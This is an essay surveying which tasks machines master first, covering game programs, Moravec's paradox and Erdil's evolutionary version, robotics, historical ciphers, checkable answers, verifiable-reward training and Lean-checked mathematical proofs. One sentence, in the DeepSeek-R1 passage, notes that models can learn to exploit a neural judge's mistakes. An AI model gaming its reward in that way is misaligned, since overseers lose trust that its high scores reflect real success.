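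Hidden information looks like a better predictor, because machines mastered every game in the table that has it in 2015 or later. However, researchers also started on those games later. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* lists only one notable poker program before 1997, ORAC, which the poker player Michael Caro was testing in 1983. Fixed-bet poker took 18 years from Loki, the University of Alberta's first poker program, whereas chess took about 40 years from its first complete program to Deep Blue. The comparison suggests that machines mastered poker late partly because researchers had neglected it. It doesn't show that poker was easier, because poker researchers also had much faster computers. Attention and difficulty are hard to separate, because researchers tend to choose games that look within reach.

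In hindsight, when machines mastered each game depended more on when a suitable method arrived than on any property of the game. Poker programs improved rapidly once regret minimisation was available, and Go programs improved rapidly once neural networks could evaluate positions. This is of little help to forecasters, because they would have to predict the method first.

### How language models play

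All of these programs were specialized. The general-purpose language models of 2025 and 2026 had no built-in search or scoring function for the same games, and at first they played chess badly. In a public tournament in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in a final in which Grok repeatedly lost its queen, according to the Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT beats Grok in AI chess final, Gemini finishes third*. *LLM CHESS* (2025) estimated o3's rating, on a low reasoning setting, at about 758. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) gives the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo an estimated rating of around 1750. Much of that gap probably comes from the tests, because continuing a written record of a game is closer to a language model's original training than answering questions about a board.

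Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran a larger comparison of models available in February 2026. In chess, each pair of models played 40 games without outside tools or a list of legal moves, and a model lost if it gave four illegal answers in a row. The weaker models often needed more than five retries a game. Most of their errors came after the opening, for which they had probably memorised standard moves, and they frequently left the king in check.

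The same models played two-player no-limit poker and Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to work out which players are secretly werewolves. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first in chess and Werewolf but eighth of ten in poker, where it folded too many hands. GPT-5.2 won the poker by a clear margin after 180,000 hands per model and came fourth in chess. Claude Opus 4.5 was eighth of eleven in chess and fourth in poker. So even among games, a model's success at one was weak evidence of how well it would do at another.

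By October 2026 the chess had improved a good deal. Bhaskar and colleagues had each model play 32 games against engines of known strength, and estimated ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their scale is that of the website Lichess, where the median grandmaster has 2730, so the figures aren't comparable with the 758 for o3. By the Elo formula, that grandmaster would score about 95% against Gemini. In ordinary positions from human games, GPT-5.6 Sol's chosen move was a serious mistake about 13% of the time, or roughly five times in a game of 40 moves. (OpenAI had already released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, which they did not test.)

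QUEEN, a small language model connected to a chess network, reached a rating of 2697 with about a thousandth as many parameters as the leading models. Its training loop was modelled on AlphaZero's. The model explained a position, then explained the positions that its best moves led to, and another program combined these into a better explanation for it to learn from. Seven rounds raised its rating by 915 points. Without the chess network, an early version lost every game. These results suggest that general models are weak at chess mainly because they haven't had this kind of training, and that their size doesn't make up for it.

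Specialist programs played chess well decades before any program could converse fluently, whereas language models learned to converse first. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that before the end of 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Nobody would have predicted that from Claude Opus 4.5's chess results a few months earlier. A chess rating still measures chess skill exactly, but it is now a poor guide to what else a general model can do.

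### Games without instructions

A game's size or complexity does not easily explain why machines struggle with unfamiliar video games. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of machine reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games. The games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals, so players have to work out what winning means as they play (ARC Prize, 2026). Chollet (2026), who devised the test series, reported that people could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%. The games are far simpler than Go, but players start without the rules and the millions of practice games that AlphaGo had.

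The lead lasted about six months. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, against a previous record of 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% on the two set-ups, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the notes-only ranking with 81.2%, according to Faisal. The human baseline also changed from the second-best player to the median player, but this raised scores only marginally, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, so it accounts for little of the rise.

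ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, because even a machine that solved a game might need much more trial and error. But with its hidden reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That median includes only people who finished the level, which makes the result more impressive.

There is some doubt about how far the skill extends. Opus 5's developers could have trained it on similar puzzles, since the format had been public for months. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

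When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, it built its own tools for each ARC-AGI-3 game, including models of the board and search algorithms. In one maze with moving guards, it wrote a path-finder, added rules for combat and checked its predictions against what happened. Shannon and his successors had to write such programs by hand for chess, whose rules they already knew. But these games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, as ARC Prize acknowledges, so a player who has worked out the rules can tell whether a plan succeeded.

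## Ordering tasks by how long humans have evolved to do them

Deep Blue could choose a winning move, but someone from IBM had to move the piece. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had been writing about this kind of gap for two decades. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) wrote that machines had been most disappointing at what people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common sense reasoning. The best-known version is in his book *Mind Children* (1988), quoted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Researchers call this observation Moravec's paradox.

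Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had about a billion years to get good at sensing and moving, so these skills feel effortless to us. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec argued that the tasks it involves are not especially hard and feel difficult because we are still bad at them.

### Rising water

A few months after Deep Blue's victory, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, illustrated this idea as a landscape of human skills being flooded by rising computing power. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The water had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier and had now reached the foothills. At that rate, it would cover the peaks within another half century, or by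 about 2047.

Evolution explains the order in this picture, and hardware explains the dates. Moravec estimated the computing power of the brain in three steps:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 trillion.

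He expected home computers to reach that figure before 2030. As a check, he noted that Deep Blue's chess chips did the equivalent of about 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and that Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

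If Moravec was right, a win at chess was evidence about every other skill, because the same growth in computing power would eventually let machines master them all. In a later essay, reproduced on organism.earth, he expected household robots with the minds of lizards, then robots that learned like mammals, then robots that rehearsed actions like small primates, and finally robots that could reason like people. He thought programs built for reasoning would continue to lack common sense.

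### Erdil's version

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, thought Moravec had found something important but that a skill's age was not enough on its own. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), he points out that basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He therefore added selection pressure as a second factor. Evolution refines a skill when individuals who are better at it have more surviving descendants, but being a gifted communicator is of little use in a species whose other members are not.

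Erdil also argues that evolution could have refined only part of what the brain does. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take about 100 terabytes to describe at one byte each. He puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, which is 250,000 times too small. The genome therefore can't contain what an adult brain knows. It can specify only the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some instincts, and each person has to learn the rest.

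Erdil estimated that a brain performs the equivalent of 10²³ to 10²⁵ calculations by the age of 30. Leading AI systems already used more computation than that in training, and far more data. If their learning methods were as good as the brain's, they would be better than people at everything. Because they weren't, the brain must have better methods for some tasks, and Erdil expected these to be the tasks that are both ancient and valuable for survival. Machines should do well sooner at recent skills, especially when they can learn from much more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

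This is hard to apply directly because nobody has a record of how strongly selection acted on each skill. Erdil instead uses the gap between the median person and the best person after equal training. Long selection tends to leave people about equally good at a skill, so a large gap suggests that selection has hardly acted on it. The gap in chess is huge. By the Elo formula, an average player rated 1500 would score about one point in 2,850 games against a player with the record rating of 2882, though some of that difference comes from training.

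The signal can also mislead. The best footballers are far better than most people would be after the same practice, which suggests that machines should master football early. But football also depends on perception and movement, which Erdil expected machines to master late. He acknowledges that this gap in ability doesn't always work well as a signal and treats it as one among many.

His list of tasks that AI would partly or fully automate relatively early has four parts:

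- **Research.** This covers the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research. The main obstacle was a shortage of good training data.
- **Software engineering.** It is as new as research, and there are far more examples to learn from.
- **Art that needs no physical skill.** Erdil names novels, music and digital art, provided that the audience doesn't care whether the artist is human.
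- **Parts of senior management.** He expected AI to make managers more productive but not to take their posts, partly for social and legal reasons.

He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because their work requires dexterity. He did not include teachers and pharmacists in this group because, although they work in person, they rarely need unusual physical skill. The list gives an order but no dates.

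*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applies Erdil's reasoning to 19,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. Management, technical and scientific jobs came out as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. Three AI models scored the tasks using criteria based on Erdil's theory, so the index is useful for showing what the theory implies for the whole labour market, but it doesn't show that the theory is right.

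### An unfair sample of tasks

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), Arvind Narayanan, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, challenges the popular claim that what is hard for people is easy for AI and vice versa. He says nobody has tested it. A proper test would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, then check how the two are related. Researchers have instead relied on examples that interest them.

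The interesting examples are tasks that are easy for only people or only machines, such as football for people and searching the web for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright a picture is, but nobody discusses those. Many others are hard for both, including predicting hit songs or share prices and reading undeciphered ancient scripts. These also get little attention, because there is little progress to report.

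A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let *a* be the number of tasks that are easy for both, *b* the number easy only for people, *c* the number easy only for machines and *d* the number hard for both. The correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is

(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

It runs from −1, where everything hard for one side is easy for the other, to +1, where the same tasks are hard for both. The table applies it to two imaginary sets of 100 tasks.

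| Tasks counted | Easy for both | Easy only for people | Easy only for machines | Hard for both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, all tasks | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| First set, most of the dull tasks dropped | 5 | 25 | 25 | 5 | −0.67 |
| First set, all of the dull tasks dropped | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 | −1 |
| Second set, all tasks | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | +0.6 |
| Second set, all of the dull tasks dropped | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −1 |

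In the first set, how hard a task is for people doesn't predict how hard it is for machines, yet dropping the dull tasks makes the paradox look like a general law. The same happens in the second set, where the truth is close to the opposite of the paradox. A list of striking examples therefore can't show whether the paradox holds.

Narayanan also rejects the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired in the 1980s worked only in closed domains, such as stacking blocks. Reasoning about law or medicine requires common sense, which is hard for machines according to Moravec's paradox. He suspects that abstract reasoning is not a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities it depends on.

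### What survives the objection

The objection is a serious problem for the popular slogan but less of one for Erdil's ordering. Forecasters don't choose tasks at random from everything conceivable. They already know that machines can play tic-tac-toe, and they want to know whether machines will threaten the jobs of accountants or plumbers first. Erdil's answer depends on evolutionary history, so it could be right even if the overall correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines were zero or positive. He explicitly rejects the view that the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated.

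Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, offers another way to defend the idea by comparing people with what is physically possible. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a few million simple steps, yet a person would need weeks to do it. People are much better suited to chess, where judging patterns helps, and even Deep Blue beat Kasparov only narrowly. On this view, machines overtake people first at the tasks brains are least suited to. That is plausible, but it becomes circular if the only evidence that brains suit a task is that machines haven't mastered it yet. Evolutionary history at least offers a way to judge which tasks suit brains without looking at what machines can do.

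Some recent studies come closer to Narayanan's proper test by measuring people and machines on the same tasks. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared them on five families of puzzles, including mazes, Minesweeper and Sudoku. The average correlation with human difficulty was 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude. Contrary to the slogan, puzzles that were harder for people were usually harder for the models too. But the study used only reasoning puzzles, so it doesn't show whether machines master reasoning before manual skill.

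*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested AI agents on longer jobs at a computer. Of the jobs that would take a skilled person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for the agents, compared with 44.4% of those that would take less than half an hour. Jobs that take people longer were again harder for machines, with an exception that fits Moravec's argument. Agents failed many of the quick jobs because they involved something visual, such as closing a pop-up window that moves. However, the agents saw only occasional screenshots, and a person working from those might also miss the window.

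### Vision and conversation came early

Vision is a difficult case for the evolutionary account. It is hundreds of millions of years old and useful for survival, so machines should have mastered it late. They did take longer with vision than with arithmetic and chess, but they matched people at sorting photographs in 2015, several years before they could converse fluently or prove important new theorems. Moravec had placed theorem proving beside chess in the foothills of his landscape. The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets the ordinary human level in vision against the work of good mathematicians, and sorting photographs is only a small part of vision. Even so, this isn't the order that Moravec's landscape suggests.

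Erdil can point to the huge supply of photographs, since his account includes data as well as evolution. But he doesn't say how much data makes up for how much evolution, so his account would fit whether machines mastered vision early or late. The main ideas behind the breakthrough of 2012–13 existed before *Mind Children* appeared, but researchers mostly lacked the graphics chips to make them work. Narayanan takes this as a warning that a supposedly hard problem can be solved suddenly. The lack of chips also partly vindicates Moravec, who had complained since the 1970s that vision researchers' computers were far too slow.

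Moravec also placed social interaction among the last skills machines would master, but language models could hold a conversation before any robot could reliably clear a table. Erdil's version fits this order better because he counts language as a skill humans evolved recently. But he wrote two years after ChatGPT appeared, so he was explaining a known result.

*CogToM* (2026) tested whether language models could work out what people believe, want or feel. On most kinds of question, the models' accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed on the answer, but the models scored below 30% on a few kinds where the experts always agreed. Models have improved since those January 2026 results, but the results suggest that "social interaction" covers skills too varied to share a single height on the map.

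### What robots could do by late 2026

Locomotion and hand-eye coordination are both among the peaks in Moravec's landscape, but robots have made much more progress at getting around than at using their hands. In August 2026 humanoid robots sprinted at superhuman speeds in Beijing, according to The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’*. Rivière and Denain (2026) found in *Where Autonomy Works* that robots were already delivering food in several cities and carrying goods around warehouses. A sprint is weaker evidence of progress than it seems, because developers can rehearse it endlessly in simulation. In Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, Jim Fan of Nvidia compares the result to a blind gymnast, whose routine goes well until an unexpected kerb or a small child is in the way.

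Robotic manual work was still mostly confined to laboratories when Rivière and Denain surveyed it in February. The main exception was picking items in warehouses, where companies can arrange everything around the robot and reliability was above 99%. No robot had assembled flat-pack furniture. In the nearest attempt, a robot held the planks while a person drove all the screws. Robots could turn a key or lace a shoe at about a fifth to a third of human speed, but there was usually no evidence that they could manage a different lock or shoe.

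By December, a robot from the French company Gobano Robotics had folded towels for 18 hours in an industrial laundry. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* reports a success rate of 99.5% at 68% of a human worker's pace. The work is acceptable and may be cheap enough to replace a human worker, but the robot folds only towels.

General-purpose models did worse at this kind of work. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, all nine got full marks for finding their way around a warehouse. None put any laundry into the washing machine, and together they racked only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71 out of 100 overall.

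Real shops and homes are harder still. Agibot, a Chinese manufacturer, had six humanoid robots work in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours. Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robots Put On 24-Hour Shift At China Convenience Store* reports that they completed 1,730 tasks, 683 of which were greeting customers. The cleaning robot left the shop after encountering a full rubbish bin and didn't return.

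All this fits Erdil's order. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, observed in September that virtually all visible AI progress was in work done inside a computer. He also warned that a video of a robot may show the only success in a hundred attempts, so the gap between computer work and physical work could be wider than it looks. But the order has been tested only briefly, and language models were already writing useful code when Erdil made his list.

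The idea that manual skills will come slowly has less support. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges for robots, including spreading peanut butter and opening a door with a key, and thought the hardest might take a year or more. He told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 within about three months. Holson lowered his estimate of how far away home robots are from at least 15 years to at least six. He didn't lower it further because a robot that works on one table may fail on another with different lighting.

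It is also unclear how much of the delay evolution explains. Robot hands are now about as dexterous as human ones but much less sensitive, and Moravec could fairly count touch as part of what evolution gave us. But there is also no collection of recorded hand movements comparable to the text on the internet, so companies pay people to wear sensors or to steer robots through chores. Some of the difficulty also comes from ordinary control software. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to stand three bottles upright using robotic arms. It succeeded in five attempts out of ten, and in all ten after the experimenters improved the control software without changing the model.

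### Old ciphers

Narayanan's examples of tasks that are hard for both people and machines included deciphering ancient scripts that nobody can read. Within the year, AI had solved many related puzzles. One was a coded letter that Napoleon's stepson sent to one of the emperor's marshals in 1809, and nobody had published a complete reading in more than two centuries. Carter Church, an engineer with no experience of historical ciphers, gave a scan of it to GPT-6 Astra, which solved it in six hours, AFP reported in The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*. The six hours were the model's running time, and Church spent a few evenings on the project, according to Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026). Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list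 since mid-September.

A cipher is usually easier than an unknown script, because it conceals a language that people can already read. The letter had about 1,300 signs of 155 kinds, with several kinds for each common letter. The model searched the web and found a partial key that a historian had compiled without connecting it to this letter. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, the key explained 33 of the 155 kinds, which made up about a third of the text, and the model worked out the rest. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is too little related material. Most undeciphered scripts have the same problem, so Narayanan's example may well hold.

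His category looks less stable, though. Church said historians had more important problems to work on, so ciphers like this one often went unattended. Some tasks may seem hard for everyone only because nobody has seriously tried them with a capable machine. Ciphers moved from that group to the tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, which fits the slogan.

Erdil's reasoning also suggests that machines would master code-breaking early, since it is a recent skill for humans. But picking hit songs is recent too, so evolutionary age gives no reason to expect machines to do one before the other. A more obvious difference is that Church could test a key by checking whether it produced sensible French, whereas a record company has to release the song and wait.

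## Ordering tasks by written rules, available examples and checkable answers

Quick tests like Church's matter because of how computers acquire skills. Programmers can write out a procedure, train a program on examples, or have it make many attempts and reward the ones that pass a check. Each technique suits different tasks, so each implies a different order in which computers would master them.

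### Procedures that people can write down

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane called a task routine if an ordinarily programmed machine can do it by following explicit rules, as with record-keeping, calculation and repetitive assembly. They classed legal writing, medical diagnosis and truck driving as non-routine because people do these with tacit knowledge, which they can use but can't put into words. Most people can recognise a friend's face, for instance, but couldn't write instructions that would let a stranger do it.

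The rule worked well for the period they studied. In American data from 1960 to 1998, they found that where employers adopted computers, people spent less of their work on routine tasks and more on non-routine mental ones. Most theories about the order in which machines master tasks lack this kind of evidence of replacement in practice.

Whether a task could be written down as rules was a poor guide to what would stay out of machines' reach. "The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) gave driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque as examples of non-routine tasks. Yann LeCun and colleagues had reported in 1998 that their system was already reading several million cheques a day, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. Nobody had found written rules for these tasks, so the developers relied on examples instead.

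A task can have clear rules and still not be routine. Chess has clear rules, but nobody can write down a practical procedure for always choosing the best move. Ordinary programming worked best for jobs like payroll, where clerks were already following a procedure.

### Plenty of examples

Examples can pass on knowledge that nobody can explain, because someone who labels a photograph of a dog only has to recognise the dog. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* describes how Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, collected labels for the ImageNet photographs through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for very small jobs. She aimed for 1,000 different pictures of every kind of object. Neural networks had languished for decades, partly because earlier collections were too small.

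The number of available examples explains some results that evolutionary age doesn't, such as machines' early success at sorting photographs. But having many examples isn't always enough. Record companies have decades of songs and sales figures and still can't pick hits, presumably because a song's success depends on much that isn't in the recording. Examples also leave gaps. In 2015, researchers showed a leading image network pure static, and it classified the static as a robin with more than 99.5% confidence because it had been trained only on meaningful pictures.

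There is also a limit to what a program can gain by imitation. A language model's average penalty is smallest when its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. If 70% of the players in a collection of games choose a mediocre move and 30% a better one, the model minimizes its penalty by giving the mediocre move a probability of 70%. A program can beat its individual teachers by combining their answers. If three labellers are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 78% of the time. To go far beyond the best teacher, a program usually needs a way to tell which of its own attempts are better. AlphaGo used the results of games it played against itself.

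### The arithmetic of checking

A checkable task is one whose answers someone can test easily and reliably. Minsky pointed out that a computer could solve any such task by testing every possible answer, given enough time. A trained language model needs fewer tests because it guesses well, so a few hundred may be enough where blind search would need more than any computer could run.

The P versus NP question in computer science is, roughly, whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It remains open, but Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances already provide most of the practical benefits that a "yes" would bring.

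Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, the attempts are independent, and the checker never makes a mistake. The chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3%. If the model instead solves 1% of problems on every attempt and never solves the rest, 500 attempts are no better than one.

Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. Of the 500 attempts, about 5 are right and 495 are wrong, so the checker accepts about 5 right answers and 25 wrong ones. Only about 17% of the accepted answers are right. The table gives this percentage for other cases.

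| Chance that one attempt is right | Checker passes no wrong answers | Passes 0.1% of them | Passes 5% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 99% | 69% |
| 1% | 100% | 91% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 9% | 0.2% |

Harder problems need more accurate checkers. A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Two independent checks that each pass 5% of wrong answers will together pass only 0.25%, which raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 17% to 80%. If both checks pass the same wrong answers, the second adds nothing.

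Machines improved faster at proofs and code than at essays largely because proofs and code are easier to check. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, with very few mistakes. Code is a little harder to check, because a program can pass its tests and still fail on other inputs. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, generated up to a million programs for a problem, discarded about 99% of them because they failed the example tests, and submitted at most ten. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li and colleagues, 2022) placed the system around the middle of human entrants. It also reports that roughly six in ten of the programs that passed the tests first collected were wrong. Adding more tests cut that to 4%.

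Essays have no test comparable to a proof-checker. If a careful reader needs ten minutes per essay, reading 500 attempts takes about 83 hours. Readers also disagree, and two of them may both overrate confident prose, so a second reader adds less assurance than a second proof-checker.

### Verifiable rewards

Developers can also use a checker during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to the same problem, a program gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the successful answers more likely. One common method scores each answer against the others:

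A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the answer's reward, m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely.

If all eight attempts fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. With a 1% success rate, this happens in 92% of groups. Minsky described a similar difficulty in 1960. On hard problems, a small change usually makes either no difference to the score or a very large one, so the score rarely shows which direction to search in. Developers therefore start with a model that has already learned from examples, and choose problems it can sometimes solve.

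DeepSeek (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that this kind of training raised a model's score on a hard American school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%. The company avoided using a neural network to judge the answers because models can learn to exploit such a network's mistakes.

According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that what matters now is whether people can verify the result of a task, rather than whether they can specify it in a written procedure. In the spring of 2026, he pointed out that OpenAI's best coding model could spend an hour restructuring a whole codebase, while the company's free voice assistant still answered simple questions badly. The comparison exaggerates the effect of checking, since the voice assistant also ran on an older model.

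### Mathematics as the main test

Researchers can write out every step of a formal proof in Lean, a programming language, and a small program called the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by trial and error from this kind of feedback. In 2024 it and a geometry program scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, one point short of a gold medal. ZME Science's *DeepMind AI Matches Top Students in Solving Math Olympiad Problems* reports that AlphaProof spent three days on three of the problems, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold, within the contestants' time limits.

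Progress on research problems began modestly. A team that included the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano tried AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes solutions and scores them automatically, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) reports that in May 2026 another system solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using a language model to propose proofs and Lean to check them.

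Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* covers the company's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October.

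The Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, bears on how the prime numbers are spread. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt in the summer in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the share of the relevant zeros known to obey it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. All 650 ideas in its first round had failed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the full proof with Claude. It came out on 20 November and consists of 17 million lines of Lean.

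By the next day Lean's users had certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they confirmed:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
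4. The proof is valid, according to several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one.

They had good reason to use more than one checker. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed that a bug in Lean, since fixed, let a tiny bogus proof of the theorem pass as correct. (Anthropic had recently used Claude to produce a real proof, which took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines.) Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another, so the checks can be treated as roughly independent.

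Alessandro Maria Masullo's rival proof, a 900-page draft written without AI, shows how much difference a fast checker makes. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, but Understanding AI reports that they were still going through it after the communities had finished checking Alpöge's. The draft was also incomplete, which probably also slowed the review.

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question from 1979. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains it with a small square of numbers, a and b above c and d, whose determinant is ad − bc and whose permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 square, each formula has more than six billion terms. Mathematicians have long known a shortcut for the determinant. The new proofs show that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute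 the permanent in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the square's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result the most important of the year in computational complexity, "for now". Nobody could have found it by trying out ways to compute the permanent, because it rules out infinitely many. But according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, both proofs come with a version in Lean, which a computer can check line by line.

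All this fits the idea that machines master checkable tasks early, but theorems still came last of Simon's three machine skills, although proofs were just as checkable in principle in 1957. The programs of the time hardly ever produced a useful step in a hard proof, and a checker doesn't help when every attempt fails. Checkability seems to speed up progress only after some other method, in this case learning from huge amounts of text, has brought the success rate above zero. AI companies also concentrated on mathematics, partly because success there is easy to demonstrate. As with poker, it is hard to separate the effect of their attention from the effect of the task itself.

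### Whether solving problems is the point

Terence Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight, which they say take time and depend on people working together.

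Alpöge's proof, which came two months later, illustrates their worry. He admitted releasing it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had chosen the approach, and Claude then supplied key steps. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he warned in a footnote that the summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". For most of history, people could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so anyone who was convinced usually had some idea of why the result was true. With Lean, people can be convinced that a result is true without knowing why.

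Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that what counts as understanding has always changed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he cites the classification of finite simple groups, an older result whose proof runs to thousands of pages, too much for any one person to fully absorb. He suggests it may also take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI's proof. That is a fair reply to complaints about length, but the older proof came from people who understood their own parts of it. The medallists' main point also still stands, because Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but cannot measure whether anyone has learned why. Machines have matched or passed the best mathematicians if the threshold is solving famous problems, but there is no agreed test for understanding.

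### Training on preferences and rubrics

Developers do have substitutes for a checker where answers are a matter of judgement. The oldest is a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. It gives each answer a score, r, such that the chance that people prefer A to B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the Elo formula in different units. A lead of 1 means people choose A about 73% of the time. The developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores.

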